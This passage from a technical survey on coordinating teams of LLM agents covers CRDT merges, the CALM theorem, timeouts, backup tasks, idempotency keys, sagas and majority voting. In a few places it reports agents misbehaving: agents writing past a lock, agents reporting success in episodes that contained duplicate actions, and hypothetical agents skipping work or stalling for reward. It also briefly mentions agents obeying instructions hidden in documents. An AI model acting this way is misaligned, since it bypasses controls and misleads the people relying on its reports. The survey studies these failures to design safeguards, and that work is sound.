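CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' proposed system, fixes an order for the agents at the start and lets them all work at once. When one agent changes something another has read, CoAgent notifies the second agent, which judges whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. If two writes land in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes and reapplies them itself, using an inverse operation that each tool registers in advance. On the ten workloads, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as agents working in turn, used 1.15 times as many tokens and stayed within 5% of their correctness.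 With no coordination, the agents were fast but passed only 13% of trials.

### Merges that cannot conflict

The agents could also store their findings in data types for which the order of edits doesn't matter. Almeida (2023) surveys these types, known as CRDTs, in *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*. Each agent edits its own copy, and the copies exchange updates. Any two copies that have received the same updates hold equivalent data, even if the updates arrived in different orders. *An optimized conflict-free replicated set* (2012) explains that this holds if concurrent updates commute, meaning that either order gives the same result. The copies then don't need an agreement protocol (covered in "Reaching agreement when some agents may send anything").

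The simplest example is a set that only grows, which agents merge by taking the union:

$$A \cup B = B \cup A, \qquad (A \cup B) \cup C = A \cup (B \cup C), \qquad A \cup A = A$$

Lists of clauses can therefore arrive in any order and any grouping, and the same list can arrive twice. The clauses from contracts 310 and 742 are both kept without a lock or a retry. To withdraw a finding, an agent adds it to a separate growing set of withdrawn entries. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) describes an online shopping cart that handles deletions this way.

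Some changes contradict each other and cannot be merged by keeping them all. *S-Bus* (2026) gives the example of two agents that record "schema uses PostgreSQL" and "schema uses DynamoDB". These name different database systems, so no merged statement preserves both. If A records a contract's cap as £1 million and B records £2 million, a CRDT can store both values and leave someone else to choose, or it can keep only the later value, which loses an agent's work just as the original overwrite did. Both designs count as conflict-free because every copy ends up the same. *Conflict-Aware Replicated Data Types* (2018) adds that ordinary CRDTs struggle with rules that must hold across the data, such as a limit on the total of all entries.

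In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) tested CRDTs with teams of up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. One agent outlined a small web application and marked the gaps, which the others claimed and filled in a shared document. Pugachev ran each of six tasks 50 times with the agents in parallel and 50 times in sequence. Every copy converged and no merge failed. Parallel runs ranged from 21.1% faster than sequential runs, on a noughts-and-crosses game, to 39.4% slower, on a program that animates algorithms, and took 13.1% longer on average.

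On the three tasks where they were slower, the parallel teams also wrote 82% to 189% more code. Pugachev calculates that they were faster per character on five of the six tasks and calls the slowdowns an artifact of code volume. But users still have to wait for the whole application, and agents that can't see each other's unfinished work may well write more code than they need. The study has no comparison with locks.

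After inspecting 60 runs, Pugachev estimates that 5–10% of runs had semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations or mismatched types. The same passage gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. If those are also conflict rates, they cannot average 5–10%.

The method of claiming gaps may also have a hole. An agent writes its name beside a gap, waits 50 milliseconds, and starts work if its name is still there. The paper gives the delay before other agents see an update as 50 milliseconds at the median and 200 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Two agents that claim the same gap together could both find their own names after the wait, and both start. The proof that only one agent can win assumes that the copies have already converged. (Elsewhere the paper puts the delay below 10 milliseconds, in which case the wait is ample.)

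### When coordination is unavoidable

The CALM theorem states exactly which tasks a team can do without coordination. Let *P*(*S*) be the output of a program that has received the set of inputs *S*. The program is monotonic if extra input never removes anything from the output:

$$S \subseteq T \implies P(S) \subseteq P(T)$$

According to the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), a program has a consistent implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. "Consistent" here means that the final output doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive.

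The union of the reported clauses is monotonic. A coordinator with 12 of the 20 lists can publish what it has, because the other eight can only add to it. It can also announce "at least one contract breaks the rule" as soon as the first clause arrives. But it has to hear from every worker before announcing "no contract breaks the rule", because the twentieth list may contain a clause even if the first 19 were empty. It also has to hear from every worker before finalizing a list of the ten worst clauses, because a late report can push an earlier clause out.

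One direction of the proof is easy, because if output only accumulates, the order of arrival cannot change the final result. The other direction requires a definition that separates coordination from simply moving data. Under this definition, a program coordinates if it must send messages however the data is distributed, even when one machine has all of it. For example, an agent that holds the findings on all 1,000 contracts still can't announce that there are no breaches until it knows that the other 19 agents have nothing to add.

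Hellerstein (2026) notes in *Complete CALM* that the original proof covered only certain database queries on one formal model of a network, although people had applied the result much more widely. The paper extends the result to any function between ordered sets of inputs and outputs, and to tasks with more than one permitted answer. According to the paper, a non-monotonic task requires a commitment, which is an irrevocable decision that rules out some possibilities. Closing the polls in an election is a commitment, and so is the coordinator's Friday deadline. "No breach in the lists received by Friday" cannot change afterwards, but it is a weaker claim than "no contract breaks the rule".

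The shopping cart example suggests a way to reach the stronger claim with less coordination. When the customer checks out, the request includes a manifest, a list of every earlier change to the cart, and each server waits until it has received all of those changes. A coordinator could keep a manifest of the 1,000 contract numbers and require an explicit "read, nothing found" for each clean contract. Once it has a result for all 1,000, it can announce the outcome without another round of messages to check whether any agent has more to report.

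The theorem doesn't guarantee that the inputs are true. If an agent invents a clause, the union will still include it, and a false report of "read, nothing found" will still count towards the 1,000.

### Clean merges that contradict themselves

Many coding teams give each agent a separate copy of the project and merge the copies afterwards with the version-control tool git. Git reports a textual conflict when two agents have changed the same block of lines. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed the merges for 747 pairs of changes that AI agents had proposed at about the same time. Git reported conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. The study did not test whether the code worked after the merges that had no textual conflict.

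Edits can merge without a text conflict and still be incompatible. *AgentRoom* (2026) points out that if two agents insert incompatible versions of a function at the same place, a CRDT will keep both and the program will no longer compile. In the contracts job, one agent might record a master agreement as capped while another records, on a separate line, that an amendment removes the cap. Both lines would merge without conflict, and the list would give the company contradictory answers about whether the same liability is capped.

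*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how often pairs of agents produce work that fits together. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents each add a different feature to the same open-source library. The features are compatible, but the agents usually have to change overlapping code. They work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. Git then merges their changes, a small model repairs trivial conflicts, and the merged code has to pass the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

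GPT-5 completed 315 tasks alone and 183 as a pair, a drop of 42%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 alone and 168 as a pair, a drop of 45%. The paper's summaries of the drop range from 30% to about 50%. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Khatua and colleagues chose features likely to conflict and used models from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about well-separated work or current models.

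Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps and made no significant difference to success, though they did reduce textual conflicts. With an ordinary git merge, messaging raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%, but once software had repaired the simple conflicts, the rate was 27.9% with or without messages, so the agents had mostly used messages to prevent conflicts that a program could fix.

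The agents tended to agree on where each would edit but neglect what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to extend the same function, one by adding an option for case-sensitive grouping. They exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, about line numbers and insertion points. One agent set the option to "off" by default, but the other reported the default as "on". Neither noticed the mismatch, and the task failed.

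In another task, one agent was to rotate photographs to their correct orientation and the other was to crop them afterwards. They agreed on the order and both predicted no conflicts. Git found none either, but the merged program cropped the photographs without ever rotating them.

### What the store can enforce

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 32% of the failures to agents that did not do what they had promised. A remedy that is only an instruction to agents will sometimes fail for the same reason. The program that stores the shared work can enforce part of each remedy, but not all of it.

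| Remedy | What the store can enforce | What still depends on the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Refuse writes from an agent without the lock | Releasing the lock promptly |
| Version check | Refuse writes based on old versions | Repairing the edit sensibly after a rejection |
| Separate files | Refuse writes outside an agent's own files | Rereading what others have changed |
| Growing set | Keep every entry and merge all copies alike | Reporting accurately and noticing contradictions |
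| Notices of changes | Notify every agent that read the old value | Judging whether the change matters |

Enforcement works only if agents have no other way to write. Some of Cursor's agents updated the file without the lock because nothing stopped them. In STORM, the engineers can reach files only through an editor that checks versions, but an agent with an unrestricted command line could bypass it. CoAgent leaves more to the agents and guarantees serializability only if they follow the rules and judge each notice correctly. In 5% of trials with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-cost model, a notified agent misjudged whether a change was relevant.

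A store can also check what a write contains. *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates* (2026) describes a system that shows an agent only part of the shared data but checks each proposed change against all of it. For the contracts, such a check could reject any entry whose quoted clause does not appear in the cited document, but it could not detect whether the agent had misunderstood the clause.

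Version checks and locks don't prevent deliberate damage. An agent can read version 9 of the findings file and write back an empty file as version 10, and neither a version check nor a lock would stop it. A set that only grows protects the other agents' entries from being erased, but it accepts any number of false ones. If agents can also withdraw entries, the store has to check who is withdrawing them, or a single agent can hide everything the others have found.

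## Slow workers and failed workers

Suppose 19 of the 20 agents have returned their lists, and the coordinator has heard nothing from the last one for an hour. That agent may have crashed, it may still be working through an unusually long contract, or its finished list may be stuck on the network. The coordinator can't tell which, because in each case it receives nothing.

### Choosing a timeout

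Some theoretical models leave out the problem of telling slow workers from failed ones. Treaster describes the fail-stop model, in which a failed machine goes silent and all the others automatically detect the failure. A later model, fail-stutter, adds machines that are unexpectedly slow but still correct. A real coordinator can't tell for certain whether a silent worker is slow or has failed, so it usually sets a timeout and treats any worker that stays silent longer as failed.

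Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of crashing silently. Otherwise it takes a random time with a mean of one hour, following an exponential distribution (many short times and a few very long ones). After *t* hours of silence, the probability that it has crashed is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95\,e^{-t}}$$

This is 13% after one hour and 51% after three. It passes 95% after six hours but never reaches 100%.

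With a short timeout, the coordinator replaces crashed agents quickly but also gives up on some that are still working. If 20 healthy agents follow this distribution and the timeout is three hours, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will time out. A five-hour timeout reduces the chance to 13%, but then a real crash holds up the job for five hours.

To choose well, the coordinator needs to know how long the work normally takes, which is hard to estimate for agents. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test suite of 12 multi-agent systems and ran systems from it repeatedly. Mostly the same agents interacted with each other from run to run, but the order of the calls changed and performance varied substantially.

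A system can be designed so that mistaking a slow worker for a failed one only duplicates some work. In MapReduce, the coordinating program (the master) pings every worker and reassigns the tasks of any that fail to answer in time. Dean and Ghemawat describe a job during which network maintenance made groups of 80 machines unreachable for several minutes. Those machines had presumably not crashed, but the master had other machines redo their work, and the job finished. If two machines complete the same task, the master ignores the second report. Unfinished tasks write only to private files, so the copies cannot overwrite each other.

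### Backup copies

MapReduce also handles slow machines that still answer pings. When a job is nearly complete, the master starts a second copy of every unfinished task and uses whichever copy finishes first.

Dean and Ghemawat tested backup copies of tasks by sorting about a terabyte of data on roughly 1,700 workers. The job took 891 seconds with backups and 1,283 seconds without them, an increase of 44%. In the run without backups, all but five of the 4,000 final tasks had finished after 960 seconds, and those five took about another 300 seconds. In a third run, with backups on, they killed 200 of the 1,746 workers several minutes in, and the job took 933 seconds, only 5% longer than normal. The five slow tasks in the run without backups therefore caused a longer delay than the loss of 200 workers in the run with backups, although the paper shows just one run of each kind. Backups typically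 increased the total computing by no more than a few percent.

Backups work because slowness usually comes from a problem with one machine, which a second machine is unlikely to share. Dean and Ghemawat mention disks whose read speed fell from 30 megabytes per second to 1, and a bug that disabled processor caches and slowed some machines more than a hundredfold. An agent can be slow for a similar reason, such as an overloaded server or a tool that hangs, and then a backup should help. But if the agent is slow because one of its contracts is 300 pages long, the backup has to read the same contract.

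Some inputs crash every worker that opens them, so running more copies of the task won't help. After a record has caused more than one crash, MapReduce's master has the next worker skip it. Dean and Ghemawat consider this acceptable for jobs such as statistical analysis of a large data set. In the contracts job, the coordinator would have to list the skipped contract as unread.

Backups can also give one task two different results. If the map and reduce functions are deterministic, MapReduce guarantees the same output as a single machine running the program without faults. Otherwise the guarantee is weaker, because two reduce tasks may use results from different runs of the same map task. Suppose one agent counts the breaches and another ranks them. If a reader's first run and its backup produce different lists, the count could include a clause that is missing from the ranking. To prevent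 this, the coordinator can choose one list and give it to both agents.

### Waiting for any *k* of *n* results

A team that has to wait for all its agents spends a lot of time waiting for the last few. Suppose *n* agents work independently, and each one's completion time is exponentially distributed with mean 1. This distribution is memoryless, so an agent that is still working after a long time has an expected time of 1 left.

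While *m* agents are running, finishes come *m* times as often as from a single agent, so the next one takes 1/*m* on average. After that, *m* − 1 agents remain, and the next finish takes 1/(*m* − 1). The expected wait for all *n* is the sum of these gaps:

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{2} + 1 = H_n$$

where $H_n$ is called the *n*th harmonic number. A coordinator that needs only the first *k* results waits for the first *k* gaps:

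$$\frac{1}{n} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-k+1} = H_n - H_{n-k}$$

For 20 agents, the expected wait is about 3.60 for all of them and about 1.51 for the first 16, so 58% of the time is spent waiting for the last four.

Stopping after 16 results works only if they contain the whole answer. In the contracts job, the remaining four agents hold 200 contracts that no other agent has read. Coded redundancy solves this problem for some computations by giving each worker a mixture of the data, so that any *k* of the *n* results determine the answer.

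Suppose the job is to multiply a large matrix *A* by a vector *x*. The coordinator splits *A* into a top half *A*₁ and a bottom half *A*₂. One worker computes *A*₁*x*, another computes *A*₂*x*, and a third computes (*A*₁ + *A*₂)*x*. If the second worker never replies, the coordinator can recover its result by subtraction:

$$(A_1 + A_2)x - A_1x = A_2x$$

Any two of the three results are therefore enough, yet each worker handles a matrix only half the size of *A*. For general *k* and *n*, the coordinator splits *A* into *k* blocks and gives worker *i* the mixture

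$$A_1 + a_iA_2 + a_i^2A_3 + \dots + a_i^{k-1}A_k$$

with a different number $a_i$ for each worker. Any *k* results then give *k* independent equations for the *k* unknown products. Storage systems use similar mixtures, called erasure codes, to survive lost disks. Dean and Ghemawat note that erasure coding would have used less network bandwidth than the two full copies of the output that their file system kept. (With more redundancy, codes can also correct wrong answers, as "Checking results when honest workers may be a minority" explains.)

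Coding makes every worker's part larger. If 16 of the 20 results must cover the whole job, each part is one-sixteenth of the job instead of one-twentieth, which is 25% more work. The table gives the expected wait for 20 workers, excluding the time needed to mix the data and recover the answer. The last column assumes that half of a worker's average time is a fixed minimum and the rest is random. This is more realistic than a purely exponential time, which sometimes has a worker finishing almost instantly.

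| Results needed | Parts of the original size | Enlarged parts | Enlarged parts, half the time fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 2.30 |
| 16 | 1.51 | 1.89 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 1.67 |

With a fixed minimum, a job that needs only 10 results takes longer than one that needs 16, because each of its workers has twice as much to do as in the uncoded job.

The method relies on linearity, meaning that the result for a sum of inputs equals the sum of the separate results. Reading contracts is not linear, so the coordinator cannot combine two contracts into a document that is as quick to read as one and then subtract the first contract's findings to get the second's. The coordinator could give a third agent both contracts, and any two of the three reports would then cover everything, but that agent would do twice the work, which is ordinary duplication. Tasks that produce written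 findings therefore need full duplicates, although coding could still help with a large numerical step elsewhere in the same job.

### Moving work to another agent

The coordinator can also take a task away from a slow agent and give it to another. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called LATTE that does this. A lead agent and four workers share a graph that records who is doing each subtask and which subtasks depend on others. Idle workers can claim any subtask that is ready to start. If a worker takes no action for four rounds, the system alerts the lead, which can release the subtask for another agent.

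The teams used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2 to analyse a data set, debug a code library and extend another library. In the comparison teams, the lead fixed every subtask and assignment at the start. LATTE's agents took 39.2 seconds on average to complete an assigned subtask, compared with 75.6 seconds in the comparison teams. The 95th percentile was 130 seconds for LATTE and 294 seconds for the comparison teams. The lead released at least one subtask in 36% of LATTE's runs.

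Mieczkowski and colleagues credit this improvement to releasing and reclaiming stalled work, but the fixed teams also lacked other features. Their workers could not claim or add subtasks, and their leads could not request checks. The number of subtasks also differed. Fixed plans averaged 8.3, while LATTE's leads began with 3.8 and their teams added more as they worked, ending with larger graphs than the fixed teams. If the added subtasks were smaller, they would have finished sooner even without reassignment.

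Successful LATTE runs also took less time overall, at 3.5 minutes against 6.0 for the fixed teams. But decentralized teams, which had no lead to release anything, took 3.7 minutes, and the paper found no significant difference in time between them and LATTE. Teams can therefore reach that speed without a lead reassigning work. LATTE had a clearer advantage over the decentralized teams in tokens, using about a third as many.

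The time that reassignment can save also depends on how long agents stall. In the earlier experiments on coding teams, the slowest agent in a round typically took only one to three seconds longer than average, so reassignment could have saved little time.

A released agent may still be working and may report a result after another agent has started the same subtask. In LATTE, a worker can mark a subtask complete only while it owns it (the lead can close one without its owner), so the coordinator can reject the late report. That rule doesn't undo edits the late agent has already made to shared files, so the files need their own protection, such as the version checks described in the previous section.

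### Retries and checkpoints

The simplest response to a crash is to run the task again, but an agent may give a different answer the second time. According to Ma and colleagues, this is because models can produce different outputs from the same input, tools can return different results, and agents decide on their next steps as they go. A retry can also change which agents and tools the rest of the run uses.

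Rerunning an agent can produce a different result, which sometimes helps because a new attempt may succeed where the first got stuck. It becomes a problem if the coordinator reruns agents whenever a result looks wrong. For example, a coordinator that expects about one breach per hundred contracts might rerun any agent that reports six breaches in 50 contracts and keep the second, shorter list. This would remove the most unusual findings, including true ones.

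A system can avoid redoing all its work by saving checkpoints, which are snapshots of its state on storage that survives a crash. After a failure, it resumes from the latest checkpoint. In the contracts job, each agent could save its findings after every contract. If an agent stops after its thirtieth contract, a replacement starts with the thirty-first.

That works well when the contracts are independent, but it loses what the first agent learned from reading the first thirty. Saving the agent's whole context would preserve that, though an agent that failed because its context window was full would restart with a full window. A checkpoint can also preserve mistakes, such as a clause the agent invented or the effects of obeying an instruction hidden in a contract. Treaster notes that rollback methods generally assume fail-stop faults, so they treat the saved state as sound.

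Rolling back one agent can force others to roll back. Suppose agent A tells agent B that a master agreement caps the company's liability, and B uses this in a report. A then crashes and returns to a checkpoint from before it sent the message. B now has a message that A has no record of sending, and when A rereads the agreement, it may decide that there is no cap. B has to return to an earlier checkpoint too, and every agent that has heard from B may have to do the same. Treaster calls this the domino effect. Saving all the agents' states as one consistent set of checkpoints avoids it but requires coordination.

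Another approach is to log unpredictable events and replay them after a crash. This works if everything between the logged events is deterministic and the system can recreate the events. For a conventional program, the events might be incoming messages and user input. For an agent, they also include the model's output. The system should save that output and reuse it during the replay, because generating it again could give a different result and change what the agent does next.

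### Actions outside the team

Restoring an agent's memory doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email. If an agent emails a supplier about a breach and then crashes, a replacement that starts from a checkpoint saved before the email may contact the supplier again.

The agent faces the coordinator's original problem when it calls an outside service. If it asks an email service to send the message and the request times out, it can't tell whether the request never arrived, is still on its way, or succeeded but the confirmation got lost. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* makes the same point about error messages, which do not prove that a request had no effect.

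*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat an action after a fault. Nine recent models worked through 25,930 simulated episodes with injected faults, doing tasks such as charging customers, sending emails and opening support tickets. They were told to perform every action exactly once. When the action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, frontier models checked the service's records before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, the records did not yet include it, and the same models created duplicates in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%. These rates apply after a fault has occurred, so they don't measure how often duplicates happen in everyday use.

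Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. An agent that sees a timeout followed by an empty record cannot tell whether the request has vanished or will arrive later. To finish the job if the request has vanished, the agent has to retry at some point, say within time *T*, so it will also retry when the request is only late. If the service's records lag by *λ*, any original request that takes longer than *T* + *λ* to go through will produce a duplicate. An agent can avoid this by waiting if it knows the longest possible delay, but few services publish one. With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, even an hour of waiting per episode worked less well than the next remedy.

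That remedy is to make the action idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a contract's status to "in breach" is idempotent, and so is adding a finding to the growing set from the previous section. Sending an email is not idempotent, but a service can make it so by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to each request. The service then carries out each request at most once, however many times it arrives.

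When Li let agents attach a key to every action, they did so in 98% of episodes, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying. By contrast, software that automatically retried failed requests without telling the agent cut the share of episodes with every action done exactly once from 72% to 50%. Agents rarely noticed duplicates and reported success in 90% of the episodes that contained one. ("Failures that ordinary machines do not produce" covers false reports of completion more generally.)

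When a task has backup copies, it matters who chooses the key. Two agents working on the same contract would probably invent different keys, so the service would treat their emails as separate requests. If the coordinator assigns one key per intended email, the service sends only the first, even if the second has different wording. Li's simulated billing service, which copies the payment company Stripe, rejects a repeated key if the details have changed. A backup agent that worked out a slightly different charge would get an error, so the customer would pay only once.

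### Undoing an action or holding it back

If an action has gone through and the rest of the job fails, the system may be able to reverse its effect with a compensating action. The method comes from databases, where a saga is a series of steps $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$, each with a compensating step $C_i$. If step $T_j$ fails, the system runs

$$C_{j-1},\ C_{j-2},\ \dots,\ C_1$$

so that it reverses the latest completed step first. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted sagas to teams of language models. In their main example, agents book a flight, a hotel and a train. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight, and the agents plan that part of the trip again.

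Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems without making real bookings. In one of them, a family had to reschedule a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Working alone, Claude 3.7 sent the host to the airport and left the oven unattended, which broke a stated rule. SagaLLM stored each person's state outside the model and used separate agents with small contexts to check the plan. The tests are therefore evidence for saved state and independent checks, but they provide little evidence about reversing actions in the outside world.

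Compensating for an action differs from undoing it. A hotel may charge a fee for a cancelled booking, and Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer did pay twice. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the compensating action also depends on its own permissions and can fail.

Later systems use separate software or a separate agent to reverse actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) pairs each tool operation with a compensating operation and combines compensation with retries. *POLAR* (2026) describes another system, STRATUS, whose undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions so it can reverse them. Such mechanisms are still rare in research on long-running agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found them in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

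Some actions have no useful reverse, so the system has to hold them back until it knows that the rest of the job has succeeded. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that sorts actions by how it can reverse them:

- Reversible actions, such as a refundable booking, happen immediately, and the system compensates for them if the job fails.
- Bufferable actions, such as edits to local files, wait in temporary storage until the job succeeds.
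- Irreversible actions, such as emails, wait at a gate. The agent receives a note that its email is in the queue, and the system sends the email or discards it at the end.

In a test with 500 emails that should go out and 500 that should not, Atomix sent all of the first group and none of the second. In a test of fault recovery, GPT-4.1 handled 30 retail tasks while each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. It completed 57% of the tasks cleanly with Atomix and between 0% and 7% with most of the alternatives, but restoring checkpoints and replaying did about as well as Atomix, at 53%. Atomix's main advantage over checkpoints is therefore its gate for irreversible actions.

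*Cordon* (2026) uses a similar design. The system makes reversible changes in a shadow copy and holds outward-facing actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole sequence.

Holding an email to the supplier in the queue stalls the agent if its next step depends on the reply. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that no system that holds actions back can make several outside actions succeed or fail together. If the job ends with two emails, the first may go out before the second fails. The gate also works only if every outside action passes through it and someone has classified each action correctly.

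### Workers that gain from speed or delay

The agents in these experiments had no stake in how long they took, so we mostly have to infer how rewards would affect the remedies. Rewards seem most likely to undermine backup copies. If the coordinator uses the first answer and pays whoever sent it, an agent that skips the reading will usually beat one that does it. Suppose each agent independently has a 10% chance of skipping, and one that skips always finishes first. With a single copy, 10% of accepted answers come from an agent that skipped the reading. With two copies, the share rises to 19%, because the coordinator discards the slower answer even when it comes from an agent that did the reading. The coordinator could compare the two answers instead, but then it would have to wait for both.

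Measurements, such as those of the Qwen3 models in the first section, show that less effort can mean more missed clauses, but there is no measured evidence that agents cut corners to finish first.

Paying by the hour gives the firm that runs an agent the opposite incentive, to work slowly. If the firm knows the timeout, it can have the agent finish just before the deadline. LATTE's alert would not reliably detect this either, because a worker that takes some small action every few rounds never counts as inactive. Reassignment also lets agents avoid difficult work, since an agent can stall on a hard contract until the coordinator gives the contract to another agent. These are also inferences, but Cursor reported that its agents avoided difficult tasks when nobody was responsible for them.

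Cutting off the slowest agents can bias the result even if every agent is honest. Suppose the 1,000 contracts contain ten breaches. Twelve agents have none in their batches, six have one each and two have two each. Writing up a breach takes time, so in the worst case the agents finish in that order. If the coordinator stops after 16 lists, it gets the 12 empty ones and four with one breach each. Those lists cover 80% of the contracts but only 40% of the breaches. A random set of 16 lists would contain eight breaches on average.

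This bias is calculated rather than measured, and it would be smaller if agents were slow mainly for reasons unrelated to what they found. Scaling up the result wouldn't correct it, because four breaches in 800 contracts gives a rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 1%. If late agents are more likely to have found something, the coordinator should send their contracts to other agents rather than leave them out.

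The controls on outside actions depend less on workers' motives, provided the coordinator operates them. An agent that chooses its own idempotency keys can repeat a payment by choosing a new key. The coordinator can prevent this by issuing the keys and holding the only access to the payment service. It should also carry out compensating actions such as cancelling a booking, because a firm that earns a fee for each completed booking has a reason not to cancel one.

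## Giving the same task to several agents and taking a vote

A backup copy helps when an agent is slow or has crashed, but not when it returns a wrong list on time. The coordinator can guard against wrong answers by giving the same contract to several agents and accepting the answer most of them report. How much this helps depends largely on how often the agents make the same mistake.

### The error of a majority vote

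Suppose five agents read the same clause and each answers "breach" or "no breach". Each agent is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if three, four or all five agents are wrong. There are ten ways to pick three wrong agents out of five, five ways to pick four, and one way to pick all five, so the probability is

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 5.8\%$$

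With nine agents the error falls to 2.0%. This is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states the theorem for committees of models, whose accuracy approaches 100% as the committee grows if their errors are independent and each model is right more than half the time. If each agent is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of five raises the error to 68%.

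### When errors have a common cause

Now suppose that half the time a common cause, such as misleading wording, settles the answer for all five agents at once. In those cases they are either all right (80% of the time) or all wrong (20%). The rest of the time they err independently, as before. The majority's error rate is then

$$0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 5.8\% \approx 12.9\%$$

Extra agents reduce only the second term, so the error never falls below 10%, however many agents vote.

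Agents can also err on the same clauses because some are harder than others. Suppose three-quarters of the clauses are easy, with an error rate of 5%, and a quarter are hard, with an error rate of 65%. Each agent is wrong 20% of the time overall, and the agents err independently on any given clause. But on a hard clause the majority is wrong more often than a single agent, and each added pair of agents raises the majority's error rate further.

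| Agents voting | Independent errors | Common cause half the time | Easy and hard clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 12.9% | 19.2% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 11.0% | 20.7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% | 25% |

In the contracts job, a vote could realistically miss hard clauses. Two models scored near zero on uncapped liability in tests by Liu and colleagues, and a vote among models like these would nearly always miss such a clause.

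*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula for the effect of correlation. If each of *n* agents is right with probability *p*, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' being right, then the share of agents that are right has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

When ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as the team grows. Otherwise it levels off at *p*(1 − *p*)ρ. Comparing this with the variance for independent agents gives an effective number of votes:

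$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In the common-cause example ρ is 0.5, so five agents are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, and adding more agents can never raise that above two. The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is wrong. In the example with easy and hard clauses, the correlation is lower (0.42), but the vote does much worse.

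### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced the same problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the most common output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

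Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

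Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from one university shared failures with programs from the other. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a poor grasp of geometry and not to the specification. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as in the example of easy and hard clauses. They also point out that they tested a single small program, and that their result means N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent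 failures predicts, not that it never works.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used 23 models in five agent products and asked each model for one version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in different languages.

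Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tried every possible trio of programs, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. However, one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two sound programs can outvote it. The share with no failures rose less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of trios. The trios that failed averaged 416 failures and never had more than 419, so nearly all of them probably failed on the same inputs. Voting removed almost all the isolated faults but could not correct a fault that two members of a trio shared.

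### Shared errors among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with an expected 13%.

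More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after allowing for whether they came from the same company. Better models may therefore not make voting work better, because their remaining errors may be the ones they share. But part of the effect could come from faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, two accurate models will tend to agree on the right one, which will count as a shared error. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

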